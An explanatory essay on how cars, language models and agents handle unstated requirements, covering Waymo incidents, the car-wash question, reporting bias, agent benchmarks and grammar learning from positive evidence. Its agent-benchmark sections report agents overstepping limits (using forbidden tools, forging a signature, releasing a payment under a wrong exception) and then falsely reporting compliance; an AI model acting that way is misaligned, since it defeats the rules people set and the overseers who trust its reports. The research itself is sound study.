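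Waymo's correction may not have been enough. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the repair was in place. Either the original fault survived in some form, or the cars had another reason to pass school buses. The 2025 filing doesn't show which explanation is right or how much of the faulty prediction method came from recorded driving.

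### A patrol car that zigzags across the freeway

Californian police sometimes clear a stretch of freeway with a manoeuvre called a traffic break. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens ahead for workers or an accident scene. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to California and found the first one confusing. But it seemed obvious that a police officer weaving across the road with flashing lights didn't want to be passed, so Hogan slowed down and stayed behind.

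On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Footage shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down (described in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A day earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on another freeway (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

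California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, mainly because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. A department spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the traffic break had contributed to the decision. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

Of the three episodes, this one is most like the café. Laws about obeying the police and keeping off the shoulder are written down, but drivers mostly have to infer what a weaving patrol car means. Recordings of good drivers would contain few traffic breaks, and in nearly all of those the recording car would be in the queue behind the police. From there, a traffic break looks much like ordinary congestion, and following the car in front is correct in both. The difference matters only to the driver at the front, who has room to pass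 the patrol car but stays behind it. A model could correctly predict thousands of drivers in the queue and still treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Neither Waymo nor the department explained in its published statements why the car tried to pass. It may have failed to recognise the patrol car, or recognised it and given more weight to something else. A similar question remains open about the incidents behind Waymo's earlier recall over construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes them to cars that wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. More training examples of construction zones might help a car that doesn't recognise them, but would help less if the car recognises a zone and gives it too little weight.

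Waymo described the recent freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both claims could be true, but a system that drives very well in ordinary traffic can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon type of situation. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that the head of NHTSA had already complained in July of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles.

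### When the officer disappears from view

In November 2026, Waymo also issued a recall because its cars could fail to stay stopped after a police officer signalled them to stop. This recall, like the one for closed freeway lanes, covered 4,488 vehicles. It came after a collision. Waymo said the car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

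Drivers have a legal duty to obey an officer directing traffic, and the cars could evidently respond to the officer's gesture. The unwritten rule is that an order to stop stands until the officer withdraws it, even if a lorry passes between the officer and the driver. Human drivers assume this, and nobody is likely to mention it when teaching someone to drive.

The public accounts don't show whether the software lacked this assumption or lost track of the officer. Recordings of good drivers might not have separated these faults either, since an officer rarely disappears for long and the driver often has to wait for crossing traffic anyway. A simple track test could help tell them apart. An officer signals a car to stop, then lowers the arm and stays in full view at an otherwise empty junction. If the car moves off, losing sight of the officer isn't the only fault. If it waits but leaves when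 a van hides the officer, the more likely cause is its tracking or its treatment of people it can no longer see.

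## Everyday requests that leave the obvious unsaid

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four leading language models whether to walk or drive to the nearest car wash, 50 metres away, to wash a car. All four recommended walking. The question doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, because people take that for granted.

The question spread quickly, and Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service, tried it on 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 models chose walking on a single try and 11 chose driving. Opper then asked each model ten times. Five models chose driving every time, 15 did so sometimes and 33 never did. The usual reasons given for walking were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

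Opper also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and 71.5% chose driving. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, is about as reliable as the average person. But 71.5% is the share of people who were right on one try, and most of them would presumably answer the same way again, whereas GPT-5 changed its answer between identical requests. Some of the other 28.5% may also have pressed a button without reading carefully.

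Opper sells tools for giving models extra context, the remedy its article recommends, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result. But it published its prompt and data, and other researchers have found the same failure.

Even a correct answer could be misleading. A model called Sonar correctly chose driving on its first try, but it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose walking.

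### What people don't bother to write

Perhaps the models never learned that the car has to be there, because hardly anyone writes it down. *Reporting bias* is people's tendency to leave out what everyone knows, as the café reviewers do when they don't mention the owner's chair. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme described the problem this causes for language models. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), for example, that the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe". A program that estimated how often things happen from how often people write about them would rate murder as more common than breathing.

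How often something appears in text depends on how often it happens and how often people mention it when it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the bananas people see are yellow and 10% are green. People mention the colour of a yellow banana once in 1,000 times and that of a green one once in 50. For every 10,000 bananas, they will mention yellow ones 9 times and green ones 20 times. Someone who has only these counts can't work out which colour is more common, however much text they collect, because they don't know how likely people are to mention each colour when they see it.

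In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) note that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. When they prompted RoBERTa, an early language model, for the colour of most bananas, it ranked green highest. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected people's judgments about the colours of 521 common objects. The language models they tested matched the colour frequencies in text better than they matched these judgments. Models also trained on images matched the judgments more closely.

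Liu and colleagues then tested much larger models on the same objects. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the colour that appears most often with the object's name in books gives the right answer 43.9% of the time. RoBERTa scored 42.9%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 82.3% after seeing five examples, and the largest version of Google's PaLM scored 80.8%. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the word counts in books.

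The larger models largely overcame this form of reporting bias, although they had trained on text alone. The word counts cover only phrases of two or three words, so they may have missed evidence that these models used. A longer passage might give an object's usual colour, and a model might learn that "most bananas" introduces a typical fact while "a green banana" doesn't. If so, the smaller models failed to extract evidence that was in the text.

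More training data has helped models less with pictures. Kamath and colleagues studied captions, which models use to learn how words relate to images. People rarely count the objects in a picture, say which is to the left of another, or list what isn't there. A fan at a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people behind the field. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of about two billion describe a spatial relation visible in the image.

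The openly available models the researchers tested scored on average 54 percentage points below people on questions about position, number, negation and time, unless their developers had trained them on data that required these skills. Larger models and datasets didn't close the gap, and neither did captions translated from other languages. Extrapolating from one family of models, the researchers estimate that matching people would take an impractical amount of data or an impractically large model. Asking annotators for the missing details worked better. Some existing instructions produced two to three times as many descriptions of number and position for the same pictures, and the researchers' own instructions also got annotators to mention negation and time.

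Scale helped with colours but not with "before", perhaps because a colour looks similar on different objects. A model can learn "black" from shoes, horses and many other things. A picture taken before a game has little in common with one taken before an exam, so "before" is harder to learn from a few captions.

The car wash example seems closer to the banana example. Plenty of text describes people driving to a car wash and closing the windows before the brushes start, so a large model could probably learn that the car has to be there. But people rarely write about deciding whether to walk to a car wash, because nobody has to think about it, and they often write about walking short distances instead of driving. The text may therefore contain the relevant fact but almost no examples of anyone using it to choose between walking and driving.

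### How distance outweighed the purpose of the trip

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined which part of the question determined the answer. They used six models with downloadable weights, so they could calculate the probability of each answer directly. Their score was

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model rates walking above driving, and all six models had positive scores in every version of the question. The researchers then replaced one part of the question at a time and measured how far the score moved. Changing the distance moved it 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal. The goal had so little effect partly because words about washing moved the score weakly towards driving, while "car" and "vehicle" moved it towards walking.

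In another test, the researchers varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The best way to get to a coffee shop depends on the distance, but a car wash requires driving at any distance. Yet all six models switched from walking to driving to the car wash somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres, much as they did for the coffee shop. At every distance, the model most sensitive to the goal preferred walking less for the car wash than for the coffee shop, but its answer still depended on how far away the car wash was.

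To find out whether the problem went beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about choices where one option looks attractive because it is near, quick or cheap, or has a name that sounds right. Often an unstated requirement rules that option out. For example, a person can't carry a sofa home on foot, and a petrol station may not change tyres. They asked 14 models each question ten times and counted a question as correct only if all ten answers were right. The models averaged 62.6%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6%. Models did worst, at 44.4%, when something had to be present at the destination, as the car does at the car wash.

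Small hints seemed to help a lot. Models scored 59.2% on prompts without a hint and 74.5% on prompts with a small one, such as emphasis on the words "my car". Emphasis adds no information about car washes, so the gain suggests the models already had the knowledge they needed.

However, some of the correct answers had little to do with the hidden requirement. The researchers paired some prompts with versions that removed the requirement. In one, the person is only going to pick up a car-wash gift card, so walking is fine. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these versions, and the average score fell from 69.2% to 50.9%. Many models apparently defaulted to the more laborious option. A model that always recommends driving would get every question about washing a car right, even if it didn't take into account that the car has to be at the car wash.

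Li and colleagues later rewrote the paper around this problem. They created 100 new pairs of questions, used people's ratings to check which answer was right in each version, and tested ten models. A model's score was how often it chose the more laborious option when the requirement applied, minus how often it chose that option when the requirement didn't apply. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always recommends driving scores 0.

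The models chose the laborious option in 19% to 28% of cases where it was unnecessary, depending on the type of requirement. When it was necessary, they chose it 92% to 100% of the time for most types of requirement, but only 73% of the time when something had to be present at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

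In the new pairs, adding a clause that stated the requirement produced gains of up to 16 percentage points in models that often missed it, but adding one that didn't state it made almost no difference. The earlier 15-point gain from slight hints may therefore be partly due to other differences between the original prompts. The researchers now consider those prompts suitable only for showing how widespread the problem is.

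One proposed remedy was to have the model list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. This raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the 500 prompts from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from prompts without the hidden requirement. On prompts where the requirement applied, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model can recommend walking because it hasn't learned that the car has to be there, or because it has learned this but doesn't use it. In the first case, someone has to supply the fact, as the annotators did for the pictures. In the second, stating the fact more often may change little, and developers may need to train models on decisions that depend on it.

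When a question has only two possible answers, getting it right some of the time isn't good evidence of knowledge, because guessing would be right about half the time. A model's explanation can be better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten, and in a correct run it explained that the car needed to be at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose driving, but it wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then recommended walking anyway. Wunderlich believes that models that failed every time could not have reached the correct answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came very close.

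Stating the requirement would help a model whether it had lacked the fact or had failed to use it, so the gains don't show which was the problem. A better test is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. A model that answers yes and still recommends walking has the fact and isn't applying it. On the available evidence, this seems the more likely explanation for most large models' failures on the car wash question, though not necessarily for small models or for questions about pictures.

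A newer test shows how often leading models have an ability but don't use it consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped into sets of four closely related prompts. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and given several tries, they could solve every set. But they averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that Google created the test but one of its rivals made the top model, which scored 92.4%.

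Part of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time. These errors are still a problem for anyone who relies on the model every day. The best models can answer most of these questions but sometimes fail to.

Pictures may be an exception. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If the models were merely failing to use what they could see, extra reasoning should have helped more. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground don't have steam rising from them. This requires counting and negation, two of the skills that Kamath and colleagues found to be rare in captions. Kelly and colleagues haven't shown that captions caused the errors, but missing training data is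 a plausible explanation.

This exam provides limited evidence about hidden requirements like the one at the car wash, because only 16 of its prompts cover common sense and basic physics. SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 everyday trick questions, is more relevant. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench site has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model tested. The best models are now about as good as this small group of people at spotting such tricks in multiple-choice questions.

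### Errands with unstated limits

A wrong answer about a car wash does little harm, because the person will notice that the car is still at home. A mistake by an *agent*, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, is more serious because the agent may delete a file or send a message before anyone notices.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested how well agents handle what users leave out. They created 205 tasks on an iPhone simulated by another language model, which followed written instructions about what each action does. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier and expects it to remove internal comments about pricing first. The agent passed only if it met every condition on a list it couldn't see.

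In one task, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, using one earbud each from the colleague's pair. The user only asks the agent to connect the earbuds, but the agent also has to switch the phone to mono, because in stereo each earbud may carry different sound. The phone's balance is also set well to the right, perhaps for the user's own hearing, so the agent should centre it. Otherwise, the person with the left earbud would hear the podcast faintly. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to press play again.

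One agent did all this in eight steps. It found and connected the earbuds, then checked the audio settings because it expected that each person would need to hear the full podcast, and discovered the skewed balance. General knowledge of earbuds would suggest mono, but the agent had to check this particular phone to learn its balance setting. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs and found that one common fault was acting without looking for such information. These agents may have had the relevant general knowledge but lacked a fact they could easily have found.

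The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks. It wouldn't necessarily mishandle half of ordinary requests, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they made tasks harder when a model succeeded. Agents also couldn't ask the user questions. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better, but newer releases didn't always score higher in these tests. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%.

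Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, adapted 48 office and programming tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete. In each of the others, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits on what the agent may do were either vague or missing. The researchers tested five models with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The table gives the average results for five of the seven versions.

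| Information in the task | Finished the work | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out a goal, agents usually failed to finish. Without the limits, they finished about as often as with the complete instructions, but every agent that finished had broken a limit. For example, one scheduling task includes tools that open protected information. The complete version forbids the agent to use them, and another version leaves out the ban. An agent given the second version can look at information it shouldn't see and still produce a good schedule, so someone who checked only the schedule would miss the violation.

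The zero in the last row looks worse than it is. The researchers judged agents by limits that nobody had told them about, and deliberately included tools that would break those limits. A careful person might guess that stored passwords are off limits, but couldn't guess every arbitrary local rule, which a newcomer usually learns from colleagues. The result shows that agents don't reliably stay within unstated limits, but not how many of those limits they could reasonably have inferred.

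Asking questions could help with such limits, but agents seldom ask when they don't realise that something is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question an agent asked had led to complete instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing. An agent may ask about a missing goal because it is hard to continue without one, but a missing ban doesn't interfere with the work.

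### Breaking a rule after reading it

Agents also break rules they have found. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 simulated workplace scenarios in which an agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule. In one version, the user states the rule in the request. In another, it appears only in an internal document that the task points to, and the agent can see from its work tools that the rule applies. The agent can't ask anyone for permission, so the right response is to do what it can, stop and report back.

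The researchers tested 12 models with downloadable weights. On average, agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and 32.2% when it was in a document. The researchers then made the agents more persistent by telling them to see the task through and sending up to six automatic reminders if they stopped early. The figures rose to 8.5% and 43.6%.

Very few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. Of the 1,016 cases in which a persistent agent broke a rule from a document, 98.3% came after the rule had appeared on its screen. Another model examined a sample of 98 cases and found that in 87 of them, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

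An agent running on the model Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant, but the payment had only one of the two signatures it needed. After the system blocked the payment, the agent tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, and the system refused. The agent then correctly stopped and reported that a signature was missing. After the second reminder, however, it released the money under an exception, even though it had noted that the exception was only for resending payments that a bank had returned. Its final report said it had followed the documentation. When the user had stated the two-signature rule in the request, the same model refused to pay even after six reminders.

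Both versions stated that the payment needed a second signature. The unwritten rule was that a request to make the payment doesn't override that requirement. Most employees would take this for granted, since the person who gave them the task has no authority to waive the requirement. The agent seems to have treated the request as more important than the document. Waymo's cars made a similar mistake when they put courtesy towards a school bus ahead of the duty to wait for it.

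Models differed widely, so this behaviour isn't inevitable. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Lee and colleagues didn't test any proprietary models, and in every scenario they designed, obeying the rule meant leaving the task unfinished. The rates therefore don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary office work, where they can usually follow the procedure and still finish.

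These results suggest that giving an agent more documents won't always solve the problem. An agent that hasn't found a rule may benefit from a clearer document, but one that has copied the rule into its notes needs a better sense of when the rule takes priority. The agent's own report may not reveal which problem it has. In the sample of violations that occurred only with persistence, the model Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules in 12 of 20 cases.

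## Learning what a grammar forbids from correct sentences alone

A small child learning to speak can't look up a rule in a document, as an office agent can. Few parents explain that "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong, so children have to work out what nobody would say from what people do say. Linguists call the sentences a learner hears *positive evidence*. *Negative evidence* is information that a sentence is wrong, such as a correction, and children get little of it. Language learning is the earliest formally studied case of the café problem, in which the log contains only permitted behaviour.

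### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about what a learner can work out from positive evidence alone. Gold defines a *language* as any set of strings of symbols. A *text* for a language is an endless sequence of strings that includes every string in the language at least once and no others. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, on every text for that language, it eventually guesses a correct grammar and never changes its guess again. It doesn't have to detect when this has happened. A class of languages is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every language in the class.

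Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

The proof uses a hostile teacher. Suppose a learner can identify every finite language, and let the infinite language consist of a, aa, aaa and so on. The teacher begins by repeating "a". An endless run of "a" is a text for the language {a}, so the learner must guess {a} at some point. The teacher then introduces "aa" and repeats it until the learner guesses {a, aa}, which it must do for the same reason. The teacher moves on to "aaa" and continues like this forever. The full sequence includes every string in the infinite language and no others, so it is a text for that language. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on the right answer.

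A learner could avoid this trap by guessing the infinite language early, but then it would fail on some finite language. A new string will eventually contradict a guess that is too small, but every string the learner hears will fit a guess that is too large. Negative evidence removes this difficulty. When each string is labeled as belonging to the language or not, a learner can go through a list of grammars and keep the first one that fits all the labels so far. Gold showed that this works for very broad classes, including ones that a learner can't identify from positive evidence.

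The theorem doesn't prove that children are born knowing some grammar, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It applies to a class that contains all the finite languages, and the possible human languages may form a much smaller class. Something must then restrict the child's guesses, but this could be a general learning preference or a memory limit instead of inborn grammar. The theorem also requires success on every text, including one from a teacher who picks each sentence to mislead the learner, which parents don't do. Finally, it requires the learner to get the language exactly right, whereas adult speakers disagree about some sentences. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) asked English speakers to rate sentences, and the ratings for "Seventeen minutes was taken by her speech" covered the whole scale.

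The theorem is even less relevant to neural networks. A language model assigns probabilities to strings rather than choosing a grammar, and it usually gives even a terrible sentence a probability slightly above zero. Researchers therefore test whether a model rates a correct sentence as more probable than a very similar incorrect one.

### When a missing sentence is evidence

A learner that uses probabilities can reject a grammar that allows too much. Suppose a narrow grammar allows ten kinds of sentence, a broad one allows those ten and ten more, and people use every permitted kind equally often. Each kind that both grammars allow then has probability 1/10 under the narrow grammar and 1/20 under the broad one. After 20 sentences of these shared kinds, the Bayes factor in favour of the narrow grammar is 2²⁰, or about a million. Nobody has corrected the learner, but the extra kinds should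 have turned up by now if they were allowed, so their absence is *indirect negative evidence*. James Horning showed in 1969 that, if sentences are sampled at random, a learner can identify a class of probabilistic grammars from positive examples.

As with the empty chair, inferring that a form is forbidden depends on how often people would produce it if nothing prevented them. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting." They do accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer," although most have probably never heard "defenestrate" in the passive. Linguists call the problem of telling forbidden forms from merely rare ones Baker's paradox.

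A learner can use other verbs to estimate how often a verb should appear in the passive. In the 100 million words that Leong and Linzen used to train their models, "drop" occurs 3,279 times in active sentences with an object and 1,146 times in the passive, so about 26% of these uses are passive. At that rate, "last" would have about 190 passives among its 727 uses, but it has only four. A verb that occurs only three times would have a 41% chance of never appearing in the passive at the same rate, so its lack of passives is no reason to think they are forbidden. "Drop" serves as the comparison here, like the second café, where nobody owns the chair by the till.

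Frequency is only part of the explanation. "Resemble" had a higher ratio of actives to passives than "last" or "cost", yet both people and models scored its passive as more acceptable. Meaning may also matter. The passive suits verbs for actions that change something, such as dropping a cup, and a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't change the hour.

Leong and Linzen tested both explanations by training new models on edited text. In one version they deleted all but 18 of the passives of "drop", so that its ratio matched that of "last". They did the same for 12 pairs of verbs. In every pair, the models' scores for the edited verb's passive fell relative to its active, but the passive nearly always remained more acceptable than that of the verb it was matched to. In another version they changed a verb's apparent meaning by putting it in sentences written for a different verb, such as "The pilot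 lasted the bomb into the water". This made passives of "cost" and "resemble" more acceptable to the models, but didn't consistently do so for "last". Frequency and meaning each explain part of what the models learned, but something else must explain the rest.

### Training without the construction

Models can also learn a construction without seeing any examples of it. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and "a five days" is wrong. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 phrases of this type in a 100-million-word collection of text. They trained some models on the full collection and others on a version that replaced these phrases with other text to keep the length the same. A model got a test item right only if it preferred the correct phrase to each of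 four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

Models trained on text containing the construction scored about 70%, and models trained without it scored 47%. The second group also rated "a blue five pencils" as worse, as people do, because it breaks a further restriction on which adjectives can appear in the phrase. Other models, trained on text in which every example had the order "five beautiful a days", scored only 37% on that order after thousands of examples. This invented order, which has no close relatives in English, was harder to learn than the real construction, which does have relatives, even when the training text contained no examples of the real one.

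Misra and Mahowald also removed other phrases to find out which related ones had helped. The models rated the missing construction lower when their training data also lacked phrases such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", in which English treats a plural quantity as a single thing. Removing "the beautiful five days", which looks like the most closely related phrase, made almost no difference. In this collection, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and the ratings also fell considerably when the researchers evened out this simpler pattern. Some of the 47% may therefore come from learning which words tend to appear next to each other, but not all of it can, because simple models that count sequences of two or four words scored zero.

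Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related constructions might matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them automatically. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they estimated how much every sentence in a Wikipedia collection had influenced a model's preference for correct examples. They excluded sentences that contained the pattern and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the collection. One pattern concerns sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where "itself" would be wrong. One helpful sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no distracting clause between subject and verb.

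When the researchers retrained the models without these 60,000 sentences, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 similar sentences at random. This happened for every pattern in all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. But the biggest losses were mostly on patterns the models had barely learned in the first place, and the filters may have missed some direct examples.

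Models don't always learn a rule from related constructions. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to generalise, and report that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found only weak generalisation. Models also do less well when they get about as much language as a small child. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech. They examined rules that linguists have used to argue for inborn grammar, on the grounds that children hear too little evidence to learn them otherwise.

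The classic example is question formation. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "will", to the front to get "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would give the ungrammatical "Did the man who read the book will leave?" For simple sentences such as "The man will leave", both rules give the same question. Sentences that distinguish the rules made up about 0.2% of the training text.

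After training on 50 million words, transformers, the usual design for language models, chose the correct question 53.8% of the time without direct examples in their training data and 54.1% with them. Guessing would give 50%. For a rule about "himself" and "herself", they scored 65.1% without direct examples and 62.1% with them. The direct examples therefore made little difference, but the models had hardly learned to form questions either way. Children master such questions at around four or five. Yang and colleagues tried building in three biases that might help, including one that imitates a small child's limited memory. These improved the models' grammar in general but didn't consistently help with the disputed rules.

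GPT-5.4, which was trained on vastly more text, scored over 90% on every part of the same test, so more text evidently helps. This weakens any claim that only inborn grammar could produce these judgments, but it doesn't explain how children learn to make them from so little language.

The kind of text matters too. English speakers say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" With 50 million words of training text, transformers trained mostly on speech, without direct examples of the question and reflexive rules, got this right 85% of the time. Those trained on Wikipedia, where "wanna" is rare, scored 51%.

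### Breaking one rule and keeping another

So far the tests have used ordinary sentences, or sentences with a single mistake, and asked which one a model prefers. A model may also have to continue a text that is already wrong. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, studied this with *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One of them contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, and mathematicians write it as aⁿbⁿ. A string belongs to it if it obeys two rules:

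1. It has as many a's as b's.
2. All the a's come before all the b's.

Every training string obeys both rules. The researchers then give the model a beginning such as bbaab, which already breaks the second rule, on the order of the letters. No continuation can repair the order, but adding one more "a" gives bbaaba, which obeys the first rule because it has three of each letter. If the model still obeys the first rule after such a prompt, it has *extrapolated* that rule.

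They trained several types of network on six such languages. An LSTM reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory after each, and the xLSTM is a newer version. Mamba also keeps a running summary, while a transformer compares symbols across the whole string. The table shows the share of broken prompts that each type completed without breaking the rule that could still be followed. The chance figures are for a program that picks symbols at random.

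| Training strings | Rule that can still be kept | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| aⁿbⁿ | Equal numbers | 15.4% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | Square brackets match | 12.7% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
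| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Paired brackets that may overlap | Square brackets match | 12.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

Transformers did best on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and nested brackets, and badly on the two languages that require an even number of a's. They also did badly on those two with prompts that broke no rule, so the problem wasn't specific to extrapolation. Transformers are known to have trouble telling whether a long count is odd or even. No type of network was best on everything.

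These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the highest accuracy each network reached during training. Results also varied a good deal between training runs. A high score can be meaningless. A much simpler linear model scored perfectly on keeping the a's before the b's when it continued broken aⁿbⁿ prompts, but only because it ended every string immediately.

### Why equal test loss doesn't settle it

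All four networks in the table obeyed both aⁿbⁿ rules perfectly on prompts like those in training. Their *test loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts new strings from the same source, was nearly the same, at 0.019 for three of them and 0.022 for the transformer. The transformer extrapolated best despite its slightly higher loss.

The reason lies in how the loss is calculated. It is an average over the beginnings of strings, weighted by how often each one occurs:

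average loss = sum over all beginnings of P(beginning) × loss on its continuation

The string bbaab has probability zero in aⁿbⁿ, so its term in the sum is zero however the model continues it. As with the café log, more data of the same kind won't help.

*Position* demonstrates this with a transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ. When given eight-letter prompts that broke the order rule, the model still kept the numbers of a's and b's equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra objective, which encouraged good continuations of such prompts in one model and bad continuations in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the broken prompts differed widely. The researchers conclude that the 43.7% must come from the transformer's inductive biases, since the loss did not reward extrapolation.

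*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 transformers trained to form English questions. Every training sentence gave the same question whether the model moved the first auxiliary or the main one, and all 79 models formed questions perfectly on sentences of that kind. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, the models split into two groups, one moving the first auxiliary and the other moving the main one.

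### Whether the simplest rule is the right one

Since the data can't determine how a model should continue a broken prompt, it isn't obvious that keeping the remaining rule is correct. Mészáros and colleagues propose a standard based on simplicity. It builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from the 1960s that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours those with short programs. In their version, each explanation is a program that gives probabilities for the next symbol after any beginning, including beginnings that never occur. Its weight is

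weight = 2^(−K) × probability it gives to the training data

where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The ideal prediction averages the predictions of all the programs, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose two programs fit the training strings equally well, but one continues bbaab with "a" and the other with "b". If the first is five bits shorter, its weight is 2⁵, or 32, times as large. An ideal learner with only these two programs would give "a" a probability of about 97%. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the starting weights stop mattering as data accumulates. Here the ratio stays at 32 to 1 however much training data is added, because both programs assign the same probability to every training string.

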